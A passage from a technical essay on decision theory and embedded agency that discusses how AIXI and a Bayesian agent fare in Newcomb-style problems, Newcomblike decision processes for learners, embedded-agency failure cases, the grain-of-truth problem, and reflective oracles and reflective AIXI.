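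Suppose that only two programs matter, one that reads the action and one with fixed contents. If the first is 9 bits longer, its weight is 1/513, or about 0.002, and AIXI takes one box. If it is 10 bits longer, its weight is 1/1025, just under 0.001, and AIXI takes both. The choice of universal machine can easily change this difference in length by one bit, so the definition of AIXI doesn't by itself determine what AIXI does in Newcomb's problem.

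### Whether AIXI would learn to take one box

In 2014, participants in an online discussion disagreed about how AIXI would play Newcomb's problem. Some thought it would take both boxes, for much the same reason as a causal decision theorist. Others thought it might take both at first but would learn to take one if it played repeatedly.

The best argument for two-boxing is that w should be tiny. An AIXI with long experience would give most of its weight to programs that resemble ordinary physics. In those programs, Omega fills the box before the choice, using information that already exists, such as AIXI's formula and history. A program in which Omega's forecast copies AIXI's future action needs a special rule that applies only to Omega. Nothing AIXI has seen supports this rule, so the extra length lowers the program's weight. Seeing Omega predict a thousand other players correctly wouldn't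 support the rule either, because the ordinary programs also explain those successes. In all the remaining programs the contents are fixed, and taking both boxes gains $1,000. Omega can follow this argument without computing AIXI's formula, so it leaves the box empty.

The other side pointed out that AIXI doesn't start out knowing where its actions take effect. It has to learn that it controls a robot arm, for example, by noticing that the arm moves when it outputs certain actions. If the contents of the box always match its action, it can learn in the same way that it controls the contents. A program also doesn't have to determine what is in the box until a percept depends on it. The special rule might add a hundred bits, but AIXI could gather that much evidence by playing. Whenever its choices vary unpredictably and the contents still match, a program with fixed contents needs about one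 more bit to get the next round right. After 91 such rounds, a 100-bit disadvantage would have shrunk to 9 bits, which is small enough for AIXI to take one box.

This seems right if AIXI's choices vary, but the two-boxers can ask why they would vary. An agent that always takes both boxes always finds the opaque box empty. The hypotheses "the box is always empty" and "the box matches the action" explain this equally well, so the evidence never favours the second.

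AIXI can learn to one-box after two-boxing once, as the second group predicted. Suppose w is 0.0008, with a weight of 0.4992 on a box that is always full and 0.5 on one that is always empty, and AIXI considers only the next reward. In the first round, one-boxing is worth $500,000 and two-boxing $500,200, so AIXI takes both boxes and finds the opaque one empty. That rules out "always full", and w rises to 0.0008 / 0.5008, or about 0.0016. One-boxing is now worth about $1,600 and two-boxing $1,000, so in the second round AIXI takes one box and finds a million dollars. It will continue to take one box unless programs with fixed contents, such as "empty in the first round and full ever after", have more than 99.9% of the weight.

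If w starts at 0.0001, it rises only to 0.0002 after the first round. An agent that considers only the next reward then takes both boxes forever. An agent that looks ahead may take one box as an experiment, which costs it $1,000 if the box is always empty. If the box matches the action, the agent gains $999,000 in this round and in every later one. With six rounds left, the expected gain is about 0.0002 × 6 × 999,000 = $1,199, so the experiment is worthwhile. With five rounds left, the expected gain is slightly too small. If w were one in a million after the first round, AIXI would need a little over a thousand remaining rounds to make the experiment worthwhile.

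The two-boxers may well be right about a single game, especially if AIXI knows a lot of physics. In a long series, their opponents have the better argument, because even a small w can make one experiment worthwhile. AIXI's definition alone does not guarantee either outcome.

### When Emma prefers one box

Hoang works out the corresponding condition for Emma, who treats Dan's choice as evidence. In his version, Omega tosses a biased coin to fill the opaque box with probability ω, its credence that Dan will one-box. Emma doesn't know ω, but she believes that Omega is a Bayesian with her prior, all her data and possibly more. Her own credence that Dan will one-box is p, and σ² is the variance of ω under her beliefs, which measures how widely she thinks Omega's forecast might differ from its average.

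If Emma learned ω, she would adopt it as her own credence, since Omega has taken account of everything she knows. Her present credence p must therefore equal her expected value of ω.

For a given ω, the coin is independent of Dan's choice. The probability that Dan takes one box and it is full is ω × ω, which averages p² + σ² over the forecasts Emma thinks possible. The probability that he takes both and the opaque box is full is ω × (1 − ω), which averages p − p² − σ². Dividing by her credence in each choice gives

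P(full | one box) = (p² + σ²) / p = p + σ² / p

P(full | both boxes) = (p − p² − σ²) / (1 − p) = p − σ² / (1 − p)

Taking one box is evidence that Omega forecast it, so the first figure is above p whenever σ² is positive, and the second is below it. The difference between them is σ² / p + σ² / (1 − p), which simplifies to σ² / (p(1 − p)). One-boxing raises the expected contents of the opaque box by R times this amount and gives up r. Emma therefore counterfactually prefers one-boxing if and only if

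r / R ≤ σ² / (p(1 − p))

This is Hoang's Theorem 2. The denominator p(1 − p) is the variance of Dan's choice, counting one-boxing as 1 and two-boxing as 0. The ratio on the right is the fraction of Emma's uncertainty about Dan that she expects Omega's extra data to remove.

The table compares two predictors when Emma is 50% sure that Dan will one-box. For each predictor, she thinks the two possible forecasts are equally likely.

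| Possible forecasts | σ² | Ratio | Expected reward, one box | Expected reward, both boxes | Emma prefers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 or 0.1 | 0.16 | 0.64 | $820,000 | $181,000 | One box |
| 0.51 or 0.49 | 0.0001 | 0.0004 | $500,200 | $500,800 | Both boxes |

Omega doesn't have to be much better than the second predictor for Emma to change her mind. Forecasts of 0.516 or 0.484 give a ratio of 0.001024, which is just enough.

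The formula for P(full | both boxes) is Hoang's Lemma 5. He states it correctly, but his proof has two slips. It equates p with the probability of two-boxing instead of one-boxing, and its last line ends with 1 − σ² / (1 − p) instead of p − σ² / (1 − p). For the first predictor in the table, that line would give a probability of 0.68 instead of 0.18. The slips do not affect the theorem, because its proof uses the lemma as stated.

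If Omega has only Emma's data, σ² is 0, so she prefers two-boxing. Hoang shows that giving Omega more data never lowers σ². If Emma becomes convinced that Omega's forecast will be extremely close to 0 or 1, the ratio approaches 1 and she prefers one-boxing whenever R is greater than r. How close the forecast must be depends on how sure she already is. If she is 99% sure that Dan will one-box, Omega's remaining doubt has to be small compared with 1%.

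Hoang thinks this explains some of the disagreement over Newcomb's problem. People who feel they know their own minds can't see how Omega could know much more, and they favour two-boxing, while those who picture an almost omniscient Omega favour one-boxing. His theorem doesn't cover the more realistic case in which Emma and Omega each have data that the other lacks, since Emma then has no reason simply to adopt Omega's credence. He expects the same pattern there but doesn't prove it.

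### Why AIXI and Emma can disagree

Both conditions compare r / R with the difference that one-boxing makes to the probability of a full box. For Emma, this difference is σ² / (p(1 − p)). For AIXI, it is w, because the probability of a full box is w + v if it takes one box and v if it takes both.

The two figures can still be very different for the same Omega. Suppose Omega studies the player, arrives at a credence of 0.9 or 0.1, tosses its coin and fills the box accordingly before the player chooses. For Emma, the ratio is 0.64, because she can infer from Dan's choice which forecast Omega probably made. An AIXI that gave all its weight to environments with this sequence of events would have w = 0. Some of these environments contain a full box and others an empty one, but AIXI doesn't treat its own choice as evidence about which it is in, so it takes both boxes however accurate it thinks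 Omega is.

AIXI can take one box only if it gives enough weight to environments in which its action affects the box's contents. Under ordinary physics, those environments describe the game wrongly, because Omega fills the box before AIXI acts. An AIXI that has learned to one-box therefore predicts well and earns a lot of money, but its account of how Omega works may be false.

### A trap for AIXI's first action

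An environment can defeat AIXI without forecasting anything. AIXI takes its first action before it has received any percepts, so that action depends only on its weights and its rule for breaking ties. If the rule doesn't involve chance, the first action is the same in every environment.

Suppose AIXI's first action is L. AIXI's environment class includes an environment that gives a reward of 0 for L and 1 for R at the first step, so AIXI gets 0 there. This environment has no access to AIXI's policy and applies the same rule to any agent. Reward independence therefore holds, but someone who had worked out AIXI's first action could still choose this environment for it.

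AIXI's choice may still have been the best one by its own weights. In the earlier example with two environments, the agent starts with L because L is rewarded in the more likely one. If the agent is in the other environment, it gets 0, but L was still counterfactually optimal. Emma is in almost the opposite position in Hoang's game. She knows where the reward is but expects Dan to miss it, while AIXI expects to do well but is wrong about where the reward is.

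An environment can withhold reward from AIXI for more than one step. After AIXI has taken L and received 0, its second action is also fixed, and an environment can give 0 for that too. For an AIXI with a lifetime of m steps, there is a list of m actions such that an environment that gives 0 for the listed action at each step, and 1 for any other, leaves AIXI with no reward. A program can contain any finite list, so this environment belongs to the class even though no program can calculate AIXI's actions in general. With two possible actions, a list of 20 takes up to 20 bits, which can reduce the environment's weight by a factor of about a million.

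## What the assumption costs in realism

Hoang exempts AIXI from his theorem but then objects that the restriction behind the exemption also makes AIXI unrealistic. He draws on *Embedded Agency* by Demski and Garrabrant (2019), a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) of the problems that arise when an agent is part of the world it acts in.

Demski and Garrabrant compare AIXI to a man called Alexei playing a video game. Alexei sees the game only on a screen and affects it only through a controller. He can hold every game he might be playing in his head, and he never has to think about his own brain, because it isn't in the game. An embedded agent has none of these advantages. It is made of the same parts as its world and is smaller than that world, so it can't hold a complete model of it. The world may also contain copies of the agent, or people who have studied it.

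Hoang's objection has four steps:

1. Any real agent is part of its environment.
2. Other parts of the environment can therefore analyse it.
3. One of them, Omega, can set the agent's rewards according to this analysis.
4. By Theorem 1, the agent then can't count on choosing well.

### Whether anyone could build the game

The first step holds for anything that runs on hardware or neurons. The second depends on what Omega has to find out. Hoang's evidence that outsiders can know people better than they know themselves is about predicting choices. He mentions Benjamin Libet's experiments, which suggest that a brain scan could reveal some decisions a fraction of a second early. He also imagines a philosopher who has put Newcomb's problem to generations of students and become good at guessing their answers. Social media companies have similar data about what their users will click on.

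These observers all predict what Dan will do, but the game in Theorem 1 requires someone who knows Emma's credences about Dan. A person's choices can be easy to predict even if nobody, including her, can tell whether her credence in a choice is 0.45 or 0.55.

Emma's credences are easier to read if she is a program, because Omega can run a copy of her on the same data and look them up. Omega doesn't have to share her prior or reason as she does, but it needs enough computing power to finish before Dan chooses. Hoang mentions Stephen Wolfram's idea of computational irreducibility, that there may be no way to find out what a program will do except to run it. If so, Omega has no shortcut. But Emma doesn't have to simulate Omega, because she can find the reward by comparing her own final credences with 1/n.

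Omega doesn't always need to know Emma's exact credences. With two boxes, it only needs to know which one she thinks she is more likely to choose. Measurement errors matter when her credences are close to 1/2, where they make the expected reward change gradually with her credences instead of jumping. As in the earlier discussion of continuity, there is then a balance point at which Emma can expect to make a good choice.

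Emma is also a perfect Bayesian, which no physical system can be. Hoang admits that exact Bayesian reasoning takes an unreasonable amount of computing power. But the proof requires only that Emma's credences over the n options add up to 1, and that she know those credences and Omega's rule.

The theorem is about what Emma expects, so Omega doesn't have to exist. It applies once she is convinced that somebody reads her credences and fills the boxes accordingly. A program that knows its operators can copy it has some reason to consider this possible.

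The third step is weaker, because it shows only what Omega could do. Few people have a reason to reward an agent for doing what it didn't expect to do. The fourth step also requires the ranking of the actions to change with the agent's credence, since changing only the size of the rewards is harmless. The objection therefore shows that AIXI's framework leaves out some situations a real agent could face, but not how common they are.

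AIXI's separation from its environment rules out more than Omega. Nothing in the environment can read or predict the agent except through its actions, nothing can alter it, and nothing can be its equal. These limits are independent. For example, a robot might keep its program secret and still be easy to damage.

### Rewards that depend on the policy

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies what happens when the environment can read the agent's policy. Its first example is a self-driving car that chooses at random each day between a careful and an aggressive style. Other drivers don't know which style it is using, so they treat it the same way every day. The careful days look better because having fewer accidents outweighs the longer journeys.

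Suppose the manufacturer then makes all its cars drive carefully. Other drivers learn that these cars rarely take risks and start cutting them off. Journeys become much longer, and some of the safety benefit disappears. The experiment measured how well careful driving works under a mixed policy, but careful driving works less well when the cars always do it.

A Newcomblike decision process, or NDP, models such cases. It is a Markov decision process with the agent's policy as an extra input. It has a finite set of states, a finite set of actions, a discount factor and two functions:

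T(s, a, π) and R(s, a, s′, π)

The transition function gives the probabilities of the next state s′ when the agent takes action a in state s under policy π. A second function gives the reward, which may also be random. If neither function depends on π, the result is an ordinary Markov decision process, and reward independence holds.

Bell and colleagues write Newcomb's problem as an NDP with one state. Let p be the probability that the policy takes one box. The predictor fills the opaque box with probability p, and a full box is worth 10. The transparent box adds 5.

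| Probability of one-boxing | Expected reward, one box | Expected reward, both boxes | Value of the policy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 5 | 10 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 10 | 15 | 10 |

Taking both boxes is worth 5 more in every row, but the best policy is always to take one.

Bell and colleagues ask what a common kind of learning program would do here. A value-based learner keeps an estimate Q(a) of the reward that follows each action and usually takes the action with the highest estimate. In a problem with one state, it can update its estimate after each reward r by replacing Q(a) with

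(1 − α) × Q(a) + α × r

where α sets how fast it learns. If it keeps trying both actions, it discovers that two-boxing pays more and does it increasingly often. The predictor responds by filling the opaque box less often, and the learner ends up with 5 instead of 10.

Their main theorem is that if such a learner's policy converges, the limit is a ratifiable policy, one under which the learner takes only actions that are best given that policy. The theorem assumes that the learner eventually takes only the actions it rates highest, and that its estimates become accurate for the limit policy. If that policy included an inferior action, the learner would eventually rate a better action higher and change its policy.

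A learner that stops exploring can go on one-boxing, because it never finds out that two-boxing pays 5 more.

Bell and colleagues also prove that an NDP has at least one ratifiable policy if its rewards and transitions change continuously with the policy. The earlier game in which Omega reads the policy has a jump at 1/2 and no ratifiable policy. Bell and colleagues expect continuity in many realistic cases, even when the environment has the agent's source code. Calculating exact probabilities from the code may not be feasible, but the environment can estimate them by running the code many times and counting the results.

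Suppose Omega runs the agent 101 times and puts the reward in the box the agent chooses less often. If the agent takes box 1 with probability 0.6, the reward is in box 1 about 2% of the time. If the probability is 0.51, this rises to about 42%. The chance that the reward is in box 1 now changes gradually with the agent's probability of taking it, instead of jumping at 0.5.

### Learners that never settle

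Even when a ratifiable policy exists, a learner may be unable to reach it. In Bell and colleagues' version of Death in Damascus, the agent gets a reward of 10 for surviving and 0 for dying, and Death picks each city with the same probability as the agent's policy does. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time, which gives an average reward of 5.

An "ε-greedy" learner takes the action it rates highest with probability 1 − ε and the other with probability ε. Suppose ε is 0.1.

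| City the learner rates higher | Expected reward in Aleppo | Expected reward in Damascus |
|---|---|---|
| Aleppo | 1 | 9 |
| Damascus | 9 | 1 |

While the agent prefers Aleppo, it goes there 90% of the time, and so does Death. Its estimate for Aleppo falls towards 1, while its occasional trips to Damascus raise its estimate for Damascus towards 9. Eventually it switches to Damascus, Death switches too, and the same thing happens in reverse. The agent never settles on either city, and its expected reward is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 9 = 1.8 throughout. Lowering ε reduces the expected reward further, to about 0.2 at ε = 0.01.

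AIXI would do no better against this Death if it broke ties by a fixed rule. It would go to one city with certainty, and Death would be there. AIXI would earn nothing, while an agent that tossed a coin would survive half the time.

A softmax learner can do better, because it chooses more evenly between actions when their estimated values are close. It takes each action a with probability proportional to exp(Q(a)/β), where Q(a) is the action's estimated value and β is a "temperature" that falls over time. Bell and colleagues tested one on a variant in which going to Aleppo pays 5 even if Death is there. The best policy, and the only ratifiable one, is to choose Aleppo two thirds of the time. In simulations, the learner reliably found this policy as long as the temperature fell slowly enough.

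In the "Repellor Problem", a softmax learner almost surely never converges. The problem has three actions arranged in a circle, and the reward for each action equals the probability that the policy takes the next one. If all three probabilities are at least 1/4, each action's reward also includes a bonus proportional to its own probability. The only ratifiable policy takes each action with probability 1/3.

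| Probabilities of actions 1, 2, 3 | Expected rewards of actions 1, 2, 3 |
|---|---|
| 0.35, 0.33, 0.32 | 2.05, 1.94, 1.92 |
| 0.80, 0.10, 0.10 | 0.10, 0.10, 0.80 |

Near the even mixture, the most common action gives the highest reward, so the learner takes it more often and moves away from the mixture. Once it takes action 1 most of the time, the bonus is gone and action 3 gives the highest reward. The learner then moves to action 3, then to action 2, then back to action 1.

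These results cover only learners that assign values to actions. Bell and colleagues suggest that a program could instead learn to predict the reward of a whole policy. In principle this avoids the problem, but they don't know how practical it would be.

### An environment that can damage the agent

In Hutter's framework, the environment can affect the agent only by sending percepts. Soares (2015), in *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World-Models*, describes a game called "Heating Up" that doesn't fit this framework. An agent faces a box of ten prizes. Action P takes one prize. Action X cracks the box open and takes all ten, but it requires the agent to reverse a hash (a function that is easy to compute but very hard to reverse). A thermometer in the box detects heat from the agent's hardware, and if the agent gets too hot, the box destroys the prizes. The reward is 1 for P and 10 for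 X if the agent stays cool, and 0 for either if it doesn't.

Two agents could output X after the same history and get different rewards, because one found a way to reverse the hash with little computation and the other overheated. An environment in AIXI's class receives only the X, so its reward can't depend on which agent produced it. The difference in reward comes from how each agent did its calculation, not from how likely it thought it was to choose X, so AIXI's framework excludes more than violations of reward independence.

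Wyeth (2025), in *Unbounded Embedded Agency*, doesn't think the overheating example is a good one. He argues that if an approximation of AIXI controls which computations its hardware runs, it will learn their effects, including the heat. If it doesn't control them, the setup is somewhat unfair, but the agent can still predict that it will overheat if it has experience of similar situations. A reader commenting on *Formalizing Two Problems of Realistic World Models* by So8res (2015), the post that announced Soares's paper, made the related suggestion that heat sensors could make the agent's hardware part of what it observes.

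Both replies help with the choice between P and X. If X has always ended with a ruined box, the agent can learn to take P and collect the reward of 1. But to earn the reward of 10, it needs a way to compute X that produces less heat, and AIXI can't compare ways of computing an action unless choosing a computation is one of its actions. As Wyeth acknowledges, whether it is depends on where one draws the boundary around the agent.

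Wyeth proposes a harder version in which overheating makes the agent's hardware carry out actions it didn't choose. He credits Samuel Alexander with a simpler example, a robot that cleans up a nuclear disaster site. Radiation in some rooms flips bits in its computer and makes it misbehave. A robot running AIXI would keep going back into those rooms, each time planning to behave properly.

An example with invented numbers shows why experience doesn't help. Suppose the reward is 10 for entering a room and cleaning it, −50 for entering it and ramming a waste tank, and 0 for staying outside. In 30% of visits, radiation turns the command to clean into a command to ram. The expected reward for entering is therefore 0.7 × 10 − 0.3 × 50 = −8.

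AIXI correctly predicts from its history that ramming gives a reward of −50 and cleaning gives 10. But its formula values each action as if AIXI will take the best available action at every later step. It therefore values entering at 10, the larger of the two, however many tanks it has rammed. AIXI has no credence that it will ram the tank, so no record of past accidents can raise it.

Wyeth and Hutter devised a repair, "hardened AIXI", which recalculates at each step what it would have chosen in the past, so that it can treat any difference between its choice and what happened as part of the environment. In the example, it learns that choosing to clean leads to a loss of 50 in 30% of cases, so it values entering at −8 and stays outside. The repair can't help an agent whose hardware has stopped working, because the agent must still be able to run its calculation.

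### Worlds that contain an equal

If two AIXIs interact, each faces an incomputable environment, which is outside the class of environments it considers, so the theorem that its predictions become accurate no longer applies. Wyeth and Hutter call such a case unrealizable. The outcome isn't necessarily bad, but the usual guarantees don't hold. Reflective oracles fix this for agents of equal power by changing the class of environments.

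Copies cause a separate problem, which also affects computable agents. In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose to cooperate or defect. Suppose both get 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the other player 0. "Psychological twins", who run the same program on the same data, make the same choice, so each gets 3 if they cooperate and 1 if they defect. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) uses this case to show what an agent misses if its prior covers only environments and it doesn't consider that its own policy and the environment may be related.

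As in Newcomb's problem, AIXI could still cooperate if it gave enough weight to environments that wait for its move and copy it. If the other player always cooperates or always defects in the remaining environments, AIXI cooperates only if this weight is above a threshold between 1/3 and 1/2, depending on how the remaining weight is divided between those two cases. In Newcomb's problem the threshold was 0.001.

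Because AIXI is incomputable, no environment in its class can contain an exact simulation of it. But an environment can run a copy of a computable approximation and reward only an action that the approximation won't take. Leike and Hutter's proof that AIXI is incomputable uses a similar construction.

The previous section's trap for AIXI must include a list of AIXI's actions, which can take a million bits for a million steps. A trap for an approximation of AIXI must include only the approximation's program and a few extra instructions, however many steps the agent runs.

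An approximation of AIXI may also be unable to represent the world it is in. Soares discusses a predictor, like the one in Hutter's computable variant of AIXI, that uses only programs up to a certain length that run for at most t steps per turn. The predictor has to run all those programs, so it takes more than t steps per turn itself. Any world that contains it must also take more than t steps per turn, so the predictor gives zero probability to its own existence. For example, with a million programs and a limit of 1,000 steps, it takes about a billion steps per turn but rules out every world that takes more than 1,000.

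*AIXI and Existential Despair* describes a problem for an approximation of AIXI that has worked out the physics of its surroundings, including the computer it runs on. Two programs then predict its percepts equally well. One feeds the agent's outputs into the computer's output wire and computes everything else from physics. The other ignores the outputs, because physics already determines what the computer will send. The second program is shorter, perhaps by 10,000 bits, because it doesn't have to specify where the outputs enter the physical world. It therefore gets almost all the weight, even though the agent's actions make no difference in it.

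A program in which all actions are equally good does not affect which action the agent chooses. According to the essay, odd programs of intermediate length would then determine what the agent does. One might give a large reward for outputting some arbitrary string of bits. A later comment under the essay replies that AIXI's weights treat actions as free inputs, and that an agent in full control of its actions can ignore the possibility that its environment computes them.

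The reply explains why the second program is harmless, but it doesn't address the odd programs, because a program still needs extra length to specify where the actions take effect. The problem is milder for AIXI, since no program can compute all of AIXI's actions from physics.

### AIXI as an ideal standard

AIXI's defenders can accept much of this, because they don't present AIXI as a design for a machine. Wyeth and Hutter describe it as a "formal gold standard" for artificial general intelligence. Soares agrees, apart from minor quibbles, that AIXI fully solves the problem Hutter set, but objects that real agents face a different one. Demski and Garrabrant use AIXI as both a foil and an inspiration, because it gives them the kind of understanding of Alexei that they want of embedded agents.

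Wyeth thinks MIRI's researchers set a very high bar for a rigorous theory of embedded agency. It would have to describe an agent that runs efficiently on real hardware, which would come close to a full design for a superintelligent machine. He prefers to study agents with unlimited computing power first, because damage to their actions can still be a problem. AIXI gives him a way to test proposed theories. If an agent is separate from its environment and can learn this, a good theory should have it end up behaving like AIXI.

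This defence works better for AIXI's unlimited computing power than for its separation from the environment. An approximation with more time and memory can get closer to AIXI, so AIXI is a natural limit in that respect. But extra computing power doesn't protect a robot from radiation or stop someone from copying a program. In the version of Death in Damascus above, the ideal agent tosses a coin, but an approximation that more closely resembled AIXI would have no reason to do so.

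Defenders can also argue that the separation is accurate for many tasks. *The World Is Bigger! A Computationally-Embedded Perspective on the Big World Hypothesis* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) gives a condition under which it holds. The paper considers worlds such as Conway's Game of Life, a grid of black and white cells in which each cell's next colour depends on its own colour and those of its eight neighbours. Such a grid can simulate any computer, so it can contain any agent with limited memory. If the outside world can influence the agent's internal state only through the cells that hold its inputs, the agent is equivalent to a policy that receives observations from a separate environment and sends it actions.

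The irradiated robot fails this condition, because radiation reaches its memory without passing through its sensors. A chess program on a well-protected computer could meet it. But the condition doesn't rule out a copy of the agent elsewhere in the grid, so a predictor could still use that copy.

Even when an environment responds to the agent's policy, the response may be small. Bell and colleagues think most real situations are only partly Newcomblike. Most of what surrounds a self-driving car reacts to what the car does, not to its policy.

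How much this matters depends on the gap between the actions' expected rewards. In the earlier example, Emma expects 0.7 from box 1 and 0.4 from box 2. If Omega adds a bonus of 0.2 to whichever box she thinks Dan is less likely to take, box 1 is better either way, and Emma can be 99% sure that Dan will choose well. If the bonus is 0.4, box 2 becomes better as soon as she expects Dan to take box 1, so she can no longer be confident that he will choose well.

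## Reflective oracles and environments that contain the agent

When two AIXIs play against each other, each is outside the class of environments that the other considers, so neither has the usual guarantee of learning to predict the other.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) points out that a Bayesian agent usually has to be more powerful than the environments it considers. An agent that plans over a larger class of environments therefore tends to fall outside that class too, so enlarging the class doesn't help by itself.

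### The grain-of-truth problem

Game theorists met this difficulty before Hutter defined AIXI. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players who repeat a game forever without knowing each other's strategies. Each player has a prior over the strategies the others might use, updates it during play and does what is best according to her beliefs. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if each player's prior gives some positive probability, however small, to the strategies the others actually use, play approaches a Nash equilibrium, in which no player could gain by changing her strategy alone. They called this positive probability a grain of truth.

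The condition is hard to meet because all the players reason in this way. The strategies that player 1 considers possible for player 2 must include player 2's best strategy, which depends on player 2's beliefs about player 1. The grain-of-truth problem is to find a large class of strategies that contains the best strategies for players whose beliefs range over that class.

Some small classes of strategies contain a best response to every prior over their own members. In the repeated prisoner's dilemma, one such class consists of the strategies "cooperate until step t or until the other player defects, then defect forever", with one strategy for each t and one that never defects first. But Leike and colleagues note that adding tit for tat, which copies the opponent's last move, breaks this property.

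The class of all strategies contains every best response, but no prior can give every strategy in it a positive weight because the class is uncountable, as Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) point out in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*.

### Nachbar's impossibility results

In 1997 and 2005 the economist John Nachbar published results that seemed to rule out any rich class. They concern repeated games like matching pennies, where no choice is always at least as good as the others and a player would rather see her opponent's choice than reveal her own. As Wyeth and colleagues state the results, no class of strategies for such a game meets all four of these conditions:

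- **Learnability.** Each player learns to predict the other.
- **Caution and symmetry.** The class still contains a strategy after a simple change to it, such as swapping heads and tails.
- **Purity.** For every strategy that randomises, the class contains a deterministic one that only ever takes actions to which the first gives more than some fixed probability.
- **Consistency.** Each player has a nearly best response available in the class.

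A rough argument for deterministic players shows how the conflict arises. Suppose player 1 wins when the coins match. Swapping heads and tails in her strategy gives a strategy that always makes the opposite choice, and by symmetry this strategy is also in the class. If player 2 uses it, player 1 loses every round. If she had learned to predict player 2's choices, she could have matched them and won, so either she hasn't learned to predict them or she isn't responding well to her predictions. Purity extends the conflict to players who randomise.

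### What a reflective oracle is

The players in matching pennies can't predict each other by reading each other's code, because if each runs the other's program to see what it will do, neither program ever finishes. *Reflective Oracles* (Fallenstein, Taylor and Christiano, 2015) adds that a halting oracle, an imaginary device that can tell whether any ordinary program will stop, doesn't solve the problem either. A machine with a halting oracle can predict ordinary programs, but in general it can't predict other machines that have one.

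Their solution is an oracle that sometimes answers at random. A machine M may toss coins and consult the oracle, and it eventually outputs 0 or 1. The query (M, p) asks whether M outputs 1 with probability greater than p, where p is a fraction between 0 and 1. The oracle is reflective if, for every such query:

- it always answers "yes" when P(M outputs 1) > p;
- it always answers "no" when P(M outputs 1) < p.

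If the probability is exactly p, the oracle may answer "yes" with any probability. Its answers to separate calls are independent, even when the query is the same.

The random answers matter for a machine that queries the oracle on whether its own output will be 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if it is "no". If the oracle answers "yes" with probability y, the machine outputs 1 with probability 1 − y.

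- If y is below 1/2, the machine outputs 1 more than half the time. The oracle should then always answer "yes", so y should be 1.
- If y is above 1/2, the machine outputs 1 less than half the time, so y should be 0.
- If y is 1/2, the machine outputs 1 exactly half the time. Any answer is allowed, including a fair coin toss.

Only the last case is consistent, and it requires a random answer. In the earlier graph of Emma's deliberation, the curve jumped over the diagonal without touching it. Here the required value of y also jumps, from 1 to 0, but every value in between is allowed at the jump. These values form a vertical line that crosses the diagonal at 1/2. Fallenstein and colleagues prove that a single oracle can be consistent for all queries.

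Leike and colleagues extend the definition to machines that may run forever. Suppose a machine outputs 1 with probability 0.5, outputs 0 with probability 0.3 and otherwise never stops. The oracle must answer "yes" for any p below 0.5 and "no" for any p above 0.7, and it may give either answer in between. Wyeth and colleagues use a stricter version, in which the oracle must pick one number in that range, such as 0.6, and answer as if this were the machine's true probability of outputting 1.

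### The two-box game with an oracle

A reflective oracle also resolves a modified version of Hoang's two-box game. The following illustration is not in his paper. Dan is a program that uses the oracle, and Emma knows the program, so her credence that he will take box 1 equals the probability that the program takes it. Omega asks the oracle whether this credence is above 1/2. If the oracle answers "yes", Omega puts the reward of 1 in box 2, and otherwise in box 1. Dan uses the oracle to find which box has the higher expected reward.

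| Emma's credence in box 1 | Answer to Omega | Expected reward, box 1 | Expected reward, box 2 | Dan takes | Consistent? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above 1/2 | Yes | 0 | 1 | Box 2 | No |
| Below 1/2 | No | 1 | 0 | Box 1 | No |
| Exactly 1/2 | Fair coin | 1/2 | 1/2 | Either | Yes |

The coin in the last row has to be fair. If the oracle answered "yes" 60% of the time, box 2 would be worth 0.6 and box 1 0.4. Dan would then always take box 2, and Emma's credence in box 1 could not be 1/2.

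With a fair coin, both choices are counterfactually optimal, so Emma can be certain that Dan will choose well by her own standard. He still wins only half the time, and even that depends on his coin being independent of Omega's. If Dan took box 1 exactly when the oracle's answer to Omega was "yes", he would always find an empty box.

This solution changes Hoang's game in two ways. Omega no longer follows a fixed rule when the credence is exactly 1/2, where Hoang's rule puts the reward in box 1. Emma can also no longer work out where the reward is.

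Theorem 1 therefore still holds, but its Omega can't be a machine that relies on a reflective oracle. If such a machine could apply Hoang's rule to this Dan, no credence in box 1 would be consistent. A machine can estimate a probability to any precision by querying the oracle repeatedly, but it can't always establish that the probability is exactly 1/2.

Emma's credence about Dan also has to be accurate. If she mistakenly gives a credence of 0.6 to Dan choosing box 1, and Omega reads that figure, the reward goes into box 2 and she is 60% sure that Dan will miss it. The steep slope discussed earlier had the same weakness, since nothing made Emma's forecast match the balance point. Here it matches because the example assumes that her credence equals the program's actual probability.

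### Reflective AIXI

*Reflective Variants of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (Fallenstein, Soares and Taylor, 2015) applies the same idea to AIXI. Reflective AIXI still plans with a weighted mixture of environments, but these environments are machines that can consult a reflective oracle. The agent uses the same oracle, so an environment in the mixture can contain another reflective AIXI.

For this to work, the agent must belong to the class of machines it reasons about. Leike and colleagues prove the two facts this requires: the mixture of all the environments is itself in the class, and a machine with the oracle can act optimally in any of these environments. The 2015 paper stated the second without proof.

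To choose between actions L and R, the agent constructs a machine that outputs 1 with probability

(V(L) − V(R) + 1) / 2

where V(L) and V(R) are the values of the two actions on a scale from 0 to 1. It then asks the oracle whether this probability is above 1/2. If L is worth 0.7 and R is worth 0.4, the probability is 0.65, so the oracle answers "yes" and the agent takes L. If the values are equal, the probability is exactly 1/2 and the oracle may give either answer, which does no harm. Ordinary AIXI has to find out whether two actions are exactly tied, but reflective AIXI doesn't. With more than two actions, it compares the best one so far with the next.

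Wyeth and Hutter call the resulting learning problem realizable because the true environment is now in the agent's class. The usual learning guarantee therefore holds again.

In the agent's model, the agent is still separate from its environment, which receives only its actions. But the environment can contain a copy of the agent's program and query the oracle about what that program is likely to do, as Omega does in the modified game. Replacing the agent but not Omega's copy would leave the expected reward for each box unchanged. An environment can therefore predict the agent and still satisfy reward independence in this limited sense.

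### Approximating the oracle

The original existence proof didn't show how to construct a reflective oracle. Leike and colleagues show that at least one is limit computable. Their program lists all possible queries and builds up a table of answers in stages:

1. At stage k, it considers the first k queries and allows only answer probabilities that are multiples of 1/2ᵏ.
2. It runs each machine in those queries for k steps and rejects any table that already breaks the oracle's rules.
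3. If a table survives, the program extends it to the next query with a finer grid. Otherwise it goes back and tries another table.

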